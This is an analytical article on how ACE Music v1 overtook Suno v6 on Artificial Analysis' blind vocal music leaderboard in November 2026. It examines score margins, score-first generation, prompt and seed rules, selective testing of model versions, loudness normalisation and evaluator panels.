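# The blind listening ranking that placed ACE Music v1 above Suno v6

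## The November 2026 result and the generators involved

In November 2026 ACE Music v1, a newcomer from China, took first place in a ranking of AI models that write and sing songs. It scored 1160 points, and Suno v6, the previous leader, scored 1144. With both models, a user types a description of a song, sometimes with lyrics, and gets back a finished recording with vocals and accompaniment. The ranking is the vocal board of Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, and it is based on votes by people who hear two songs without knowing which model made which.

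ACE Music v1 replaced Suno v6 at the top of the vocal board between 3 and 11 November. On 3 November the board's page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, listed thirteen models. Suno v6 was first with a score of 1144, and ACE Music v1 was not listed. The news site Decrypt reported the new leader on 11 November, and Chinese outlets followed. A 15 November article from the technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026), puts ACE Music v1 at 1160, 16 points ahead of Suno v6. DoNews' 18 November column, *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜*, gives both scores.

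ACE Music's score of 1160 comes from press reports of the board, not from a statement by Artificial Analysis or the model's maker. There is little reason to doubt it, since the outlets agree with each other and their figure of 1144 for Suno v6 matches the board on 3 November. DoNews leaves out the margin of error and the number of votes behind ACE Music's score, and a 16-point lead is small enough for both to matter. The columnist seems to have felt this too, first denying that luck played a part and then conceding some near the end.

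The result also applies only to music with vocals. Artificial Analysis ranks instrumental music separately, and Suno v6 still held first place in that ranking with a score of 1148, according to DoNews.

Artificial Analysis had run such contests before. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one for images that the general public judged. For music, Artificial Analysis counts only the judgments of a private panel of vetted listeners, according to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. The company says it wants to help users choose between popular and strong models, and that it takes no money from providers for a listing or a good result.

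In outline, each model generates a track from the same prompt, such as a request for a slow reggae song about rain. An evaluator hears two of the tracks with the models' names hidden and picks one, which is called a blind pairwise comparison. One vote carries little information, but over thousands of votes some models win more often than others, and against stronger opponents. Artificial Analysis feeds the votes into a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a strength and uses any two strengths to calculate the chance that one beats the other. The company then converts the strengths into Elo scores, on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 16-point lead means about 52 wins in 100.

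### ACE Music v1 and its maker

Timedomain, the company behind ACE Music v1, was founded in 2018, according to DoNews. 量子位 calls the company ACE, after its products. Musicians know it for ACE Studio, which Recording Magazine describes as its flagship. ACE Studio began as a singing synthesizer. A producer enters a melody and lyrics, and the program returns a natural-sounding human vocal, according to Sound On Sound's review. Version 2.0 added more of the tools a music studio needs. But singing is the company's original specialty, and DoNews fairly points out that its win came in the vocal ranking.

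The company turned to generating whole songs later. 量子位 reports that Guo Jing, the founder and chief executive, watched Suno turn generating songs from a single sentence into a mass-market product, and has since said his greatest regret is not training a music model sooner. Work began in March 2025 on a music foundation model, a large general model on which a company can build several products. Both Chinese accounts of the win give 18 months as the time from start to first place, but March 2025 to November 2026 is closer to 20.

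In July, 祝 (2026), in *AI 每天生产 1000 万首新歌，Spotify 等平台最终会消亡*, asked Guo why the company trained its own model when so many AI products run on other companies' models. He answered that rival music firms did not open their models to outside developers and that he saw no mature open model either. The company put its own large music model into service in December 2025, and Guo said revenue multiplied within four or five months. In October 2026, 硅星人's *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？* (2026), a profile of the company, called its in-house model ACEx and reported that a song cost about a fifth as much as one from Suno v5.5. How ACE Music v1 relates to ACEx is unclear.

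The same profile describes the training data. With users' permission, ACE Studio records what professionals keep, delete and change as they work, and it had about three million such records. It also had about 500,000 records of preference. When a user asks the program for inspiration, it offers two finished tracks, and the company records which one the user favours, discarding cases where, for instance, the user barely listened. Artificial Analysis evaluators make a similar choice, so if ACE Music v1 learned from these records, it trained on something very like the test. This is not improper, since the product is meant to please listeners, and Suno has preference data of its own.

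Ordinary users reach ACE Music at acemusic.ai. They can type a request, hum a tune, play a few notes on the keyboard or upload a picture or a video; a second mode lets them supply lyrics, melody and chords. Free accounts can make up to ten songs a day. Downloads and commercial use require a $9.90 monthly subscription, which covers up to 500 songs. When the 量子位 reporter tried it, each request returned two songs, usually in under a minute.

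ACE Music v1, the model behind its company's commercial service, is easy to confuse with ACE-Step, the same company's family of open models. *ACE-Step* (Gong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these, and *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much faster successor that runs on a home graphics card with less than 4 GB of memory. The 1160 points are ACE Music v1's score, and no ACE-Step model was on the vocal board of 3 November.

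### A score before the sound

The Chinese reports single out a feature called "Symbolic CoT". CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Most song generators go straight from the prompt to audio, so a user who dislikes one chord cannot edit it directly, because the chord exists only as part of the sound.

ACE Music first turns the prompt into a score that represents the notes, beats and chords as symbols. A person can edit this score, and so can a language model, because it can read the symbols. ACE Music then generates the audio from the score, including any edits.

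In the company's demonstration, the team asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a medley of Chinese hits from around 2000. According to 量子位, Claude researched eight songs online, picked out their choruses, brought them to a common tempo and key, arranged the transitions and wrote an 88-bar score. It then called ACE Music, which turned the score into a five-minute recording.

This is a good demonstration of editing, but it has little to do with the vocal leaderboard, because evaluators hear only the finished track and never see or edit a score. Symbolic CoT can have won votes only if writing the score first makes the song better.

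No published test shows that for ACE Music v1. The nearest evidence concerns a different model. Yuan, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *YuE2*, built an open song generator on the same principle, and the connection is close: Ruibin Yuan, who led the work, is also ACE's chief scientist. YuE2 writes its score in ABC notation, a way of setting down music in plain text. The score fixes tempo, metre, key, sections, chords and melody. Next the model writes a coarse outline of the sound, 25 symbols for each second of music, and last it fills in the acoustic detail, from which a decoder makes the stereo recording. With *y* for the description and lyrics, *s* for the score, *c* for the outline and *z* for the acoustic detail, the paper writes the process as

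p(s, c, z | y) = p(s, c | y) · p(z | y, s, c)

The first factor on the right is the probability of a score and outline given the request. The second is the probability of the acoustic detail given the request, score and outline. All of the audio therefore depends on a composition the model has already generated. It is not publicly known whether ACE Music v1 is built the same way.

YuE2 can also skip the score, so Yuan and colleagues could test the score's effect within a single trained model. They generated songs from 192 prompts, with and without a score, making two candidates each way and keeping the one whose lyrics a speech recogniser transcribed more accurately. Experts then compared the songs in blind pairs. In 211 judgements of overall quality, they preferred the song with a score 49.3% of the time and the song without one 34.6% of the time; the rest were ties. A difference this large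 is unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.007). Experts also preferred the songs with a score for melody, by 44.0% to 29.5%, and for chord progression, by 39.0% to 21.0%.

With ties split evenly, the planned songs win about 57 times in 100. ACE Music's lead over Suno v6 is equivalent to winning about 52 times in 100. A benefit as large as YuE2's would be more than enough to explain that lead, which is the best argument for giving Symbolic CoT some of the credit.

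It is not a very strong one. The experts were not Artificial Analysis's evaluators, and the main setting in YuE2's training included the score, so the model may simply have had less training without it. A bigger problem is that the same experts preferred Suno v6 to YuE2 by 59.3% to 31.6%, even though YuE2 had its score and the researchers had picked its best song out of eight. Writing the score first seems to improve a model's output, but not enough for YuE2 to beat Suno v6 in this comparison.

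Other generators also plan a song before producing audio, though 量子位 calls ACE's idea original. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator that first writes a plan in ABC notation, with chords, bars and a melody. The open *ACE-Step 1.5* has a language model write a "song blueprint" first, although Yuan and colleagues note that this plan covers tempo, key, duration and structure and does not write out melody and harmony together. None of these other models was on the vocal board on 3 November, so the board cannot show whether planning alone explains ACE's result. The firm's long experience with voices and its records of what musicians prefer are at least as plausible as explanations, and no published experiment separates them.

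### Suno v6

Suno v6 was two months old when ACE Music v1 displaced it. Suno's co-founder and chief executive announced it on 9 September in *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), which presents it as the work of a partnership with the music industry, including Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. It comes in three versions. The flagship, v6, is for paying subscribers and is meant to produce reliable, polished results. Subscribers also get v6-wild, a less predictable version that Suno recommends for finding ideas. The third, v6-mini, is faster and open to everyone.

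Suno v6 has its own way of addressing the difficulty of changing one detail, such as a chord, in a generated song. Users can ask in ordinary words for a gospel choir in the chorus or a change to one word of the lyrics, and Suno promises to leave the rest of the song unchanged. ACE gives users a score instead. The vocal leaderboard doesn't measure either approach, because each model receives only the prompt.

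The partnerships changed the model's training data. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Axios that the company had built v6 from scratch and trained it on licensed Warner music and data from Suno's users. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) adds that Suno also used technical lessons from its earlier models and what it had learned about users' preferences. Music from BMG and from participating artists of Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore was only then being added to the training data. Warner was among the record companies that sued Suno in 2024, and Believe had blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno as recently as April. Other lawsuits continued, including a class action that the songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians had filed the week before the launch.

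So ACE Music v1 overtook a rebuilt Suno model, not a refinement of earlier ones. Rebuilding a model on licensed music might lower its quality, so it would be useful to know whether listeners prefer v6 to the Suno models before it. The vocal board doesn't include that comparison. On 3 November it listed no earlier Suno model, and Suno was retiring the old ones as v6 rolled out.

Suno was much larger than the newcomer, ACE. Axios, citing company figures, reported that more than 100 million people had used Suno by September and that over two million were paying for it. ACE had about 100,000 paying users in October, according to 硅星人. Because the ranking hides the generators' names, this difference in fame does not influence the vote.

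Two of the three v6 versions were on the vocal board before ACE Music v1 arrived, with the flagship in first place and the free v6-mini in second. The experimental v6-wild was not listed.

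## Choosing the models, prompts and settings

### Which models can enter

A model can enter the vocal leaderboard only if it writes its own lyrics. Artificial Analysis supplies a prompt without lyrics, and the model has to return a finished song. Evaluators therefore judge the lyrics along with everything else, and a model with better vocals can lose because its lyrics are worse.

The rule suits people who type one sentence and want a song back. It is less useful to songwriters who bring their own lyrics, because they only need to know how well a model composes and sings. It also didn't obviously help ACE, which specialised in singing lyrics written by other people.

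The rule also excludes generators that can't write lyrics. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public listening contest that admits them. In that contest, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the lyrics for any singing model that needs them, including the original ACE-Step, so votes for ACE-Step partly reflect GPT-4o's lyrics. On the vocal board, the service under test supplies the lyrics, although the rule doesn't stop a provider from running a separate language model behind the scenes to write them.

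A model that meets the rule may still be left out, because Artificial Analysis also considers its importance in the industry and its performance. It mostly tests models it can reach through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A model appears on the board only after it has received a minimum number of votes. First place therefore means first among the models that Artificial Analysis chose to test. On 3 November, it listed thirteen models from only six product families.

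### The prompts

Artificial Analysis draws its prompts from a curated set covering a range of musical styles. It also adds user-submitted prompts of 25 to 200 characters after reviewing them. Both tracks in a comparison come from the same prompt.

Two hundred characters is only thirty-odd words, though, which leaves the tempo, the structure and often the singer up to the model. This favours generators that produce good results without detailed instructions over those that are good at following them. Shulman says that Suno v6 recognises more of the terms musicians use for vocals, instrumentation and structure, and that it can work from audio, images and video, but a short text prompt makes little use of these abilities.

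A generator may be able to ignore part of a prompt and still win votes if the song is good. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a study of software that predicts how people judge music, analyzes listeners' votes from Music Arena. The software estimated how musical each track was and how well it matched its prompt, and the musicality estimates explained the votes far better. This result may not carry over to Artificial Analysis's evaluators, because it relies on software estimates and a different group of listeners.

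Each prompt has one genre tag, such as pop, hip-hop or jazz and blues. Artificial Analysis uses the tags to calculate a separate ranking for each genre once that genre has enough votes. A single tag is a crude label for a song that mixes styles, but it means each vote counts toward only one genre ranking.

The overall score pools the votes from all genres, so it depends on the share of prompts in each genre. A model that was unusually good at hip-hop would score higher if a third of the prompts asked for hip-hop than if a tenth did. The *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* addresses this problem for images by counting each category of use and ability equally towards the overall score. Artificial Analysis' music methodology has no such rule and does not give the number of prompts in each genre.

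The language of the prompts could also matter. The image prompts are all in English, but the music methodology doesn't specify a language. The 量子位 reporter who tried ACE Music found more room for improvement in its Chinese songs than in its foreign ones. A board with many Chinese prompts might have been harder for ACE. But this is one reporter's impression, and the reporter admitted to being less able to spot mistakes in unfamiliar languages.

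### One track, three minutes, seed 42

Each model makes one track per prompt. Artificial Analysis asks for about three minutes of music, or the closest length the model supports. This keeps most tracks roughly comparable, but a model limited to two minutes has less time to develop a song, as well as less time to make mistakes. Kim and colleagues also allow tracks of different lengths in their contest, but they hide the length from listeners so that it does not sway them.

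The seed is a number that sets the starting point for a generator's random choices. With the same prompt, settings and seed, a model will normally produce the same track again. Artificial Analysis uses seed 42 wherever a provider allows one to be set. Fixing the number in advance prevents anyone from trying a hundred seeds and keeping the best song. One model may still get a luckier result than another, because each turns the number into music in its own way. Where a provider offers no seed, the track is whatever the model happened to produce.

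For other missing settings, Artificial Analysis uses the closest supported value or the provider's default, and it keeps a model's settings the same for every track. Defaults favour companies that have tuned them well, but they are also what most customers hear, so using them seems fair in a ranking meant to help people pick a product.

The limit of one track matters most, because it differs from how people use these products. ACE Music returns two songs for each request, and the 量子位 reporter kept the better one. A simple calculation shows how much that second song is worth. Suppose two generators are equally good. One makes two songs, the user keeps the better of them, and it then competes against a single song from the other generator. There are three songs in all, and each is equally likely to be the best. Two of the three came from the first generator, so it wins two times in three. On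 the Elo scale, odds of two to one correspond to

400 · log₁₀(2) ≈ 120 points.

This assumes that the user and the evaluator agree about which song is better. Tastes differ, so the real advantage is smaller. But 120 points is far more than ACE's 16-point lead, so a test would be worthless if only one company could submit the better of two songs. Artificial Analysis's rule prevents that, and would also rule out picking the best of eight songs, as the YuE2 researchers did.

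Allowing only one track per prompt puts uneven generators at a disadvantage. A second attempt helps them more than steady ones, because the better of two very different songs can be much better than the average. Suno's experimental v6-wild, for example, could do poorly under this rule and still please a user who is willing to try several times.

### One prompt through two generators

An invented prompt might read, "Slow reggae song about waiting for rain, warm male voice, hopeful last chorus." It is 77 characters long, well within the limits. Artificial Analysis would give it a genre tag and send it to two imaginary generators, A and B.

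A writes three verses about a farmer watching the clouds. B writes one verse and a chorus that repeats "rain, come down", so the two songs differ before there is any music. A then plans a score at a slow tempo, while B generates audio directly, at a faster tempo that some listeners wouldn't call slow. A accepts the length and seed settings, so it returns three minutes of music and would return the same track on a second run. B always makes two-minute songs and has no seed setting. Its singer happens to sound warm and convincing this time, but might have slurred the chorus on another run.

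If an evaluator compares songs A and B and prefers B because of the singer, the vote records only that B won. The vote would be the same if the evaluator had preferred B for its shorter lyrics or quicker tempo, so a model's score doesn't show what the model does well.

Some of these differences, such as an unusually poor vocal from B or a lucky take from A, even out over many prompts. But if B always makes two-minute songs and tends to play slow music too fast, both affect its score however many votes it receives.

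Luck in a single take may also count more than once. Artificial Analysis prepares each track before it enters the contest, so the same recording can appear in several comparisons. If that recording has B's warm singer, B benefits each time. The remedy is to use more prompts, because extra votes on the same recording only measure that recording more precisely.

### Choosing a version before entering

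All these rules apply once a model is in the test. A developer usually has to choose which of several versions of a new model to release. If it chooses using its own listening tests, the ranking remains a fair test, because the evaluators' votes played no part in the choice. Fairness becomes a problem when a developer can privately enter several versions in the ranking, look at their scores and publish only the best.

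The best score will then be partly luck. Suppose a developer enters *N* versions of exactly equal quality. Each measured score is the true score β plus a random error with standard deviation *s*. On average, the highest of the *N* scores is

β + *s* · *c*(*N*),

where *c*(*N*) is the average of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

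For a model with 3,000 votes, about as many as each model on the vocal board had on 3 November, the random error from its own votes is about 6 Elo points. Votes between evenly matched models behave like coin tosses, and 3,000 tosses leave an error of about 0.9 percentage points in the win rate. Near the middle of the scale, one percentage point equals about 7 Elo points. A developer that tested two equally good versions and published the one that scored higher would therefore gain about 4 points on average. The gain would be about 10 points with ten versions and about 14 with fifty.

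In 2025, researchers and the operator of Chatbot Arena argued over this effect. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by asking members of the public to vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies were testing many unreleased models there and could withhold scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 private models there in the first three months of 2025. The researchers saw no private models from academic laboratories.

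They also tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operator that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. Arena, which ran the ranking and had a reputation to defend, disputed much of the paper. It said that any developer could test versions before release, as far as capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between them was statistical noise.

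Arena is right about that, but the researchers were worried about this noise. A developer who can discard the 1052 and publish the 1069 gains 17 points without improving the model. But one pair of copies can't show the average gain, and the calculation above gives a much smaller figure for equal versions.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer testing more and more versions. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but their fuller account gives about 50 points from twenty. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more versions can only raise the expected best score. Arena replied that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions to vary, and that this assumption was unrelated to its ranking. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain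 of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the calculation above.

Much of the disagreement is about what should count as a gain. When versions differ in quality, picking the top scorer mostly picks a better model. Suppose the true scores of ten versions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and the random error is still 6. The top scorer would score about 32 points above the average version. Only about 3 of those points would be luck, and the rest would be a real advantage, at least with the people voting. Arena also makes this argument, and says that helping developers find their best model is good.

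The comparison could still be unfair. Singh and colleagues simulated a weaker family of models overtaking a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could test several versions while the other developer entered only one. The winning entry might deserve its score, but the other developer might have had a better version that it never got to test. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score and limiting each developer to a few versions at a time, such as three.

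Developers can also learn from private testing what the ranking's users ask for. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of test questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have preferred the trained model. Music prompts pose a similar risk, because a provider can see the requests that reach its servers. Artificial Analysis replaces some of its image prompts every month, partly to keep developers from tuning their models to them. It also rotates its music prompts, but it hasn't published a schedule.

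Arena also argued that the luck fades, because the lucky early votes become a smaller share of a model's total as it collects new ones. An 11-point bonus after 3,000 votes would fall to about 5.5 points after another 3,000. The bonus shrinks only if new votes keep coming. On the vocal board, every model had between 3,037 and 3,337 votes on 3 November, and older models had hardly more than recent ones. A lucky start might therefore last longer there than in a busy public contest.

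Arena's rules have since become stricter in some ways. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a developer then releases one of them, its score is preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Arena has not adopted the proposal to publish every score.

The tested model may also differ from the released one. Willison (2025) quotes the chatbot ranking's operator as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental Llama 4 model it entered had been customised to appeal to human voters. The operator then added the publicly released version to the ranking separately. Under the 2026 rules, a developer that offers early access through Arena must confirm in writing that the model it will release is identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

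### Artificial Analysis's own rules

Artificial Analysis's music methodology has no rule about testing models before release. Its rules for images come closest. Under them, the company covers services that "are, or will be, publicly available", benchmarks some of them early, and decides how many variants of one model to list. The rules do not limit how many variants a developer can test or require the scores of dropped variants to be published.

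The company has ranked an unreleased model in at least one other field. In April 2026, a video generator called Happy Horse took first place on the company's text-to-video board before anyone had publicly named its maker. The Star's *Alibaba claims viral happy horse AI model in latest breakthrough* (2026) reports that Alibaba made the model and that it was still in beta testing. An unreleased model could conceivably enter the music board too, but the article doesn't mention Alibaba testing several versions and hiding the weaker ones.

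Artificial Analysis has a safeguard against developers submitting a special model. In an interview for Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the company's founders explained that a laboratory sometimes gives them private access to a model, which might not be the one its customers get. So they also run their tests through accounts that the laboratory can't trace to them, which they call their "mystery shopper" policy. They described using it for tests of intelligence and speed, but did not say whether they use it for music. The policy can reveal that a developer swapped models, but not that it tested ten versions and released the best to everyone.

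The founders also said that the company sells private benchmarking to AI companies. A developer could use such a service to compare versions before release. This could create the same bias if votes from the private test counted towards the public score, but not if the chosen version started with fresh votes, because its earlier luck would not carry over.

There is no public evidence that ACE or Suno tested hidden versions on the vocal board. ACE also had 500,000 records of which track users preferred, which could have helped it compare versions without votes from Artificial Analysis's evaluators.

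## Preparing the tracks and collecting blind votes

Before a track enters the contest, Artificial Analysis converts it to a standard file format and adjusts its volume, because a song can win votes just by being louder than its rival.

### Why the volume has to match

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, measured what volume alone does to people's judgement of speech. They took computer-generated sentences and made copies that were 6 decibels (dB) louder, which doubles the height of the sound wave and changes nothing else. Fifteen listeners compared pairs of clips and could call a tie. They preferred the louder copy at a rate of 61.2%. On the Elo scale, that rate corresponds to

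400 · log₁₀(0.612 / 0.388) ≈ 79 points,

about five times ACE Music v1's lead over Suno v6. The figure is rough, because only 12 of the pairs tested volume and a spoken sentence is not a song.

The evidence for music is less consistent. SoundGuys' *What's the loudness war?* (2021) asserts that listeners reliably prefer the same piece of music played louder, and lets readers test this with two excerpts that differ by 2 dB. *Is Loud Music Better?* (Inglis, 2011) found no reliable preference for louder versions. Inglis sent a pop song, a jazz song and an electronic track to SoundOut, a service that collects anonymous reviews, each at its original volume and at 3 and 6 dB below it. Eighty reviewers rated each version. The overall ratings of the three versions were too close to tell apart. On a narrower measure, market potential, the loudest jazz version scored higher than the quieter ones, but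 the quietest electronic version scored 13% higher than the loudest.

The difference may come from the method. SoundOut's reviewers heard each version among unrelated songs, so they had nothing to compare its volume with. Huo and colleagues found a similar contrast in software that judges speech. All five programs that compared clips in pairs favoured the louder one, but the preference mostly faded when programs scored one clip at a time. One program gave both versions identical scores and still picked the louder one in a direct comparison. If people behave the same way, volume matters most in paired comparisons like those Artificial Analysis runs. *Automatic Audio Equalization with Semantic Embeddings* (2026), a study of software that adjusts the balance of bass and treble, also matched the loudness of all its music before asking people which of two versions they preferred.

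### One gain for the whole track

Artificial Analysis measures loudness in LUFS, a unit that approximates how loud a recording sounds to people. The values are negative, so a track at -9 LUFS is louder than one at -16. The company aims for an integrated value, the average over the whole track, of -16 LUFS. It raises or lowers the entire track by one fixed amount, like turning a volume knob.

Turning a track up can cause trouble, because a digital file has a maximum level, and anything above it distorts. Artificial Analysis therefore stops raising the volume when the track's highest peak reaches -1 dBTP, which is 1 dB below that maximum. If *L* is a track's loudness and *P* its highest peak, a quiet track with room to spare gets a boost of

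*g* = the smaller of (-16 - *L*) and (-1 - *P*).

For a track that is too loud, only the first term is needed, and it is negative. For example, a track at -9 LUFS is turned down by 7 dB, to exactly -16 LUFS.

A track at -20 LUFS with peaks at -3 dBTP needs a 4 dB boost, but that would push its peaks to +1 dBTP, above the maximum. It gets only 2 dB, which brings its peaks to -1 dBTP and its loudness to -18 LUFS, so it plays 2 dB quieter than most of the other tracks.

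This happens to quiet tracks whose peaks are more than 15 dB above their average loudness, such as a sparse ballad with a few hard drum hits. If the effect that Huo and colleagues measured also held for songs and were proportional to the loudness difference, a track 2 dB below the target would be at a disadvantage of about 26 Elo points in every comparison. A model with one such track in ten would lose only 2 or 3 points overall. A lower loudness target would avoid most of these cases. Huo and colleagues set some of their speech recordings to -23 LUFS, and at that level a song's peaks could be 22 dB above its average before the cap applied.

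Artificial Analysis doesn't use compression or limiting, which could have brought the ballad up to -16 LUFS by reducing its peaks, and it leaves the balance of bass and treble alone. The drum hits stay as sharp as the generator made them, but the song is slightly quieter. If a generator compresses its own songs to make them loud, Artificial Analysis removes the extra volume but not the dense sound, which evaluators can like or dislike.

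Songs matched for average loudness can still differ in volume at a given moment. A song that opens with a soft piano and builds to a loud chorus can measure -16 LUFS, as can one that stays at the same volume throughout, but the first will sound quieter in its opening seconds. An evaluator who decides early could therefore favour the second because it is louder.

Finally, Artificial Analysis re-encodes every track as an MP3 at 320 kilobits per second and 44,100 samples per second, whatever format the provider delivered. It also removes artwork and the provider's metadata, the text stored inside the file, which could reveal the model's name. It doesn't convert mono tracks to stereo or stereo tracks to mono, so a model that produces mono audio is judged on that narrower sound.

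### Casting a vote

Evaluators must listen to at least 10 seconds of each track before choosing one. On Artificial Analysis's public voting page, visitors can restart a track, switch between the two, and vote for the left or right one. The page has no shortcut for a tie. The company doesn't say whether its private evaluators use the same page, but under its rules they also choose the track they prefer.

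An evaluator who likes both songs equally still has to pick one, so the choice is close to a coin toss. Suppose 100 evaluators compare two songs. If they all have a real preference, they might split 52 to 48. If 60 don't care and divide evenly, while the other 40 split 22 to 18, the total is the same. ACE's lead over Suno v6 implies roughly this win rate, and the vote totals don't show whether listeners have divided tastes or hardly notice a difference.

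Researchers disagree about whether listeners in paired comparisons should be allowed to answer "no preference". *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a study of software that cleans up recorded speech, allowed that answer but describes its effects as a matter of debate. ISO 5495, the international standard for paired comparisons, takes the opposite approach. The option separates indifference from disagreement, but people can use it to avoid a difficult choice, and their thresholds for calling a tie differ.

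Evaluators may recognise a generator even when its name is hidden. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026), a paper on software that predicts listeners' choices, points out that each generator has its own timbre, mixing and style. Artificial Analysis hides the names until the evaluator has voted. If it then reveals them, as the public page does, someone who votes hundreds of times could learn to recognise Suno's singers. A newcomer such as ACE Music v1 would be harder to recognise at first. Recognition could help or hurt Suno, depending on what the evaluator thinks of the company. No one has published a test of whether this happens.

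### Ten seconds of a three-minute song

Ten seconds is about 6% of a three-minute song and may cover only an instrumental introduction and a line or two of singing. The invented reggae prompt from earlier asked for a "hopeful last chorus", and an evaluator who stopped after ten seconds could not know whether either generator had produced one.

The opening may also be the wrong part to judge. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* lists the handling of very long temporal dependencies among its generator's remaining weaknesses, meaning that distant parts of a song may not fit together. A chorus might return with a different melody, or the song might break off. Evaluators will vote against a generator for this fault only if they listen long enough to hear it.

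Ten seconds is only the minimum, and Artificial Analysis doesn't publish how long its evaluators listen. The closest figures come from *CMI-RewardBench*, which recorded playback while 31 annotators compared generated tracks. They listened to each track for a median of 13.5 seconds and an average of 22.8 seconds. Half the tracks lasted 30 seconds or less, so the annotators often heard a good part of the music. They spent somewhat more time on longer tracks, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and they usually decided before the track ended.

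The same researchers tested how well their software could predict listeners' choices from the opening alone. On votes from the public contest Music Arena, the software picked the winner between tracks of one to two minutes 64.2% of the time from the first ten seconds and 81.1% of the time from up to two minutes. For longer tracks, the figures were 59.5% and 67.3%. The voters therefore probably responded to more than the opening, although the researchers had trained the software on the longer excerpts, which puts the ten-second version at a disadvantage. On their own annotators' votes on the quality of tracks over two minutes long, the software did slightly better with the opening (76.0%) than with the longer excerpt (73.7%).

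On the vocal board, the effect of short listening depends on each model's strengths. It would hide some of the benefit of ACE Music's score-first method if that method mainly improves how a song develops, but it would help ACE Music if the company's experience with singing gives its model an attractive voice from the first line.

### One choice for everything

Evaluators give no separate marks for vocals, lyrics, fit to the prompt or originality. Artificial Analysis publishes one overall score per model, and its genre rankings use the same single choice. A songwriter who wants the most natural voice and an advertiser who needs a jingle to match a brief exactly both have to use a score that combines both qualities.

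Other studies show how much such a mixture can hide. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) asked separately which of two clips people preferred and which better matched the description, with 7,800 questions prepared of each kind. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), a paper on training a music generator with several quality measures at once, had professional annotators answer four questions about each of 100 pairs, with five answers to every question. Against the older generator MusicGen, the new model's wins exceeded its losses by 17 percentage points on audio quality but by only 2 points on overall preference, where the margin of error was about 12 points. On fit to the prompt, the new model was 3 points behind. An overall vote alone would have shown a near tie and missed the clear improvement in audio quality.

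Musical quality and fit to the prompt often go together. The annotators for *CMI-RewardBench* chose the same track for both in 3,309 of 4,027 comparisons, or 82%. In the other 718, they chose one track for musical quality and the other for fit to the prompt. An evaluator for Artificial Analysis has to decide alone which quality matters more in such cases.

Originality is even harder to judge from a pair of songs. An evaluator who hears one reggae track can't tell whether the generator uses the same chorus for every reggae prompt, or whether the melody closely follows a song the evaluator has never heard. Kim and colleagues warn that votes in their own contest may reflect quality more than diversity, which could eventually make generators sound more alike. Any developer that trains its model to win paired comparisons runs the same risk.

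### Who the evaluators are

Artificial Analysis calls the members of its panel "validated private evaluators". Anyone can vote on the public page, but under the methodology for the current boards, those votes don't count towards the scores. The embedded *Music Arena Leaderboard* page still describes a ranking based on crowdsourced preferences and offers visitors a personal ranking after 30 votes.

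Because the panel is closed, a company can't ask its customers to vote for it, and a crowd of fans who recognise Suno's sound can't tip the result. But everyone else has to trust the panel, and Artificial Analysis doesn't state in its methodology how many evaluators there are, how it selected them, what "validated" involves, whether it pays them, which languages they speak or whether they have any musical training.

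The vote counts indicate how much work the panel did. On 3 November the thirteen models had 41,542 votes between them. Each comparison involves two models, so the panel made about 20,800 comparisons, assuming none included a model missing from the list. At the minimum of 20 seconds per pair, the listening alone would take about 115 hours. Hearing both songs in full, at three minutes each, would take nearly 2,100 hours.

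The same vote total could come from a few evaluators or many, and one person's taste has more influence when there are few. With 20 evaluators, each would have cast about 1,040 votes, and one person's dislike of heavily processed vocals could affect a twentieth of the total. With 500, each would have cast about 40, and individual preferences would largely cancel out.

How evaluators are paid could influence how they listen. Payment per vote rewards them for moving on after ten seconds, while hourly payment doesn't. The languages they understand affect how they judge lyrics. A nonsensical line in a Chinese song loses votes only among evaluators who understand Chinese, because the others hear the words as part of the sound. It's less clear that a lack of musical training is a problem. Trained musicians may hear a clumsy chord change that others miss, but most people who use song generators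 aren't trained musicians, and a ranking meant for them might reasonably rely on untrained listeners. Nobody outside the company knows whether the evaluators have musical training.

### The academic Music Arena

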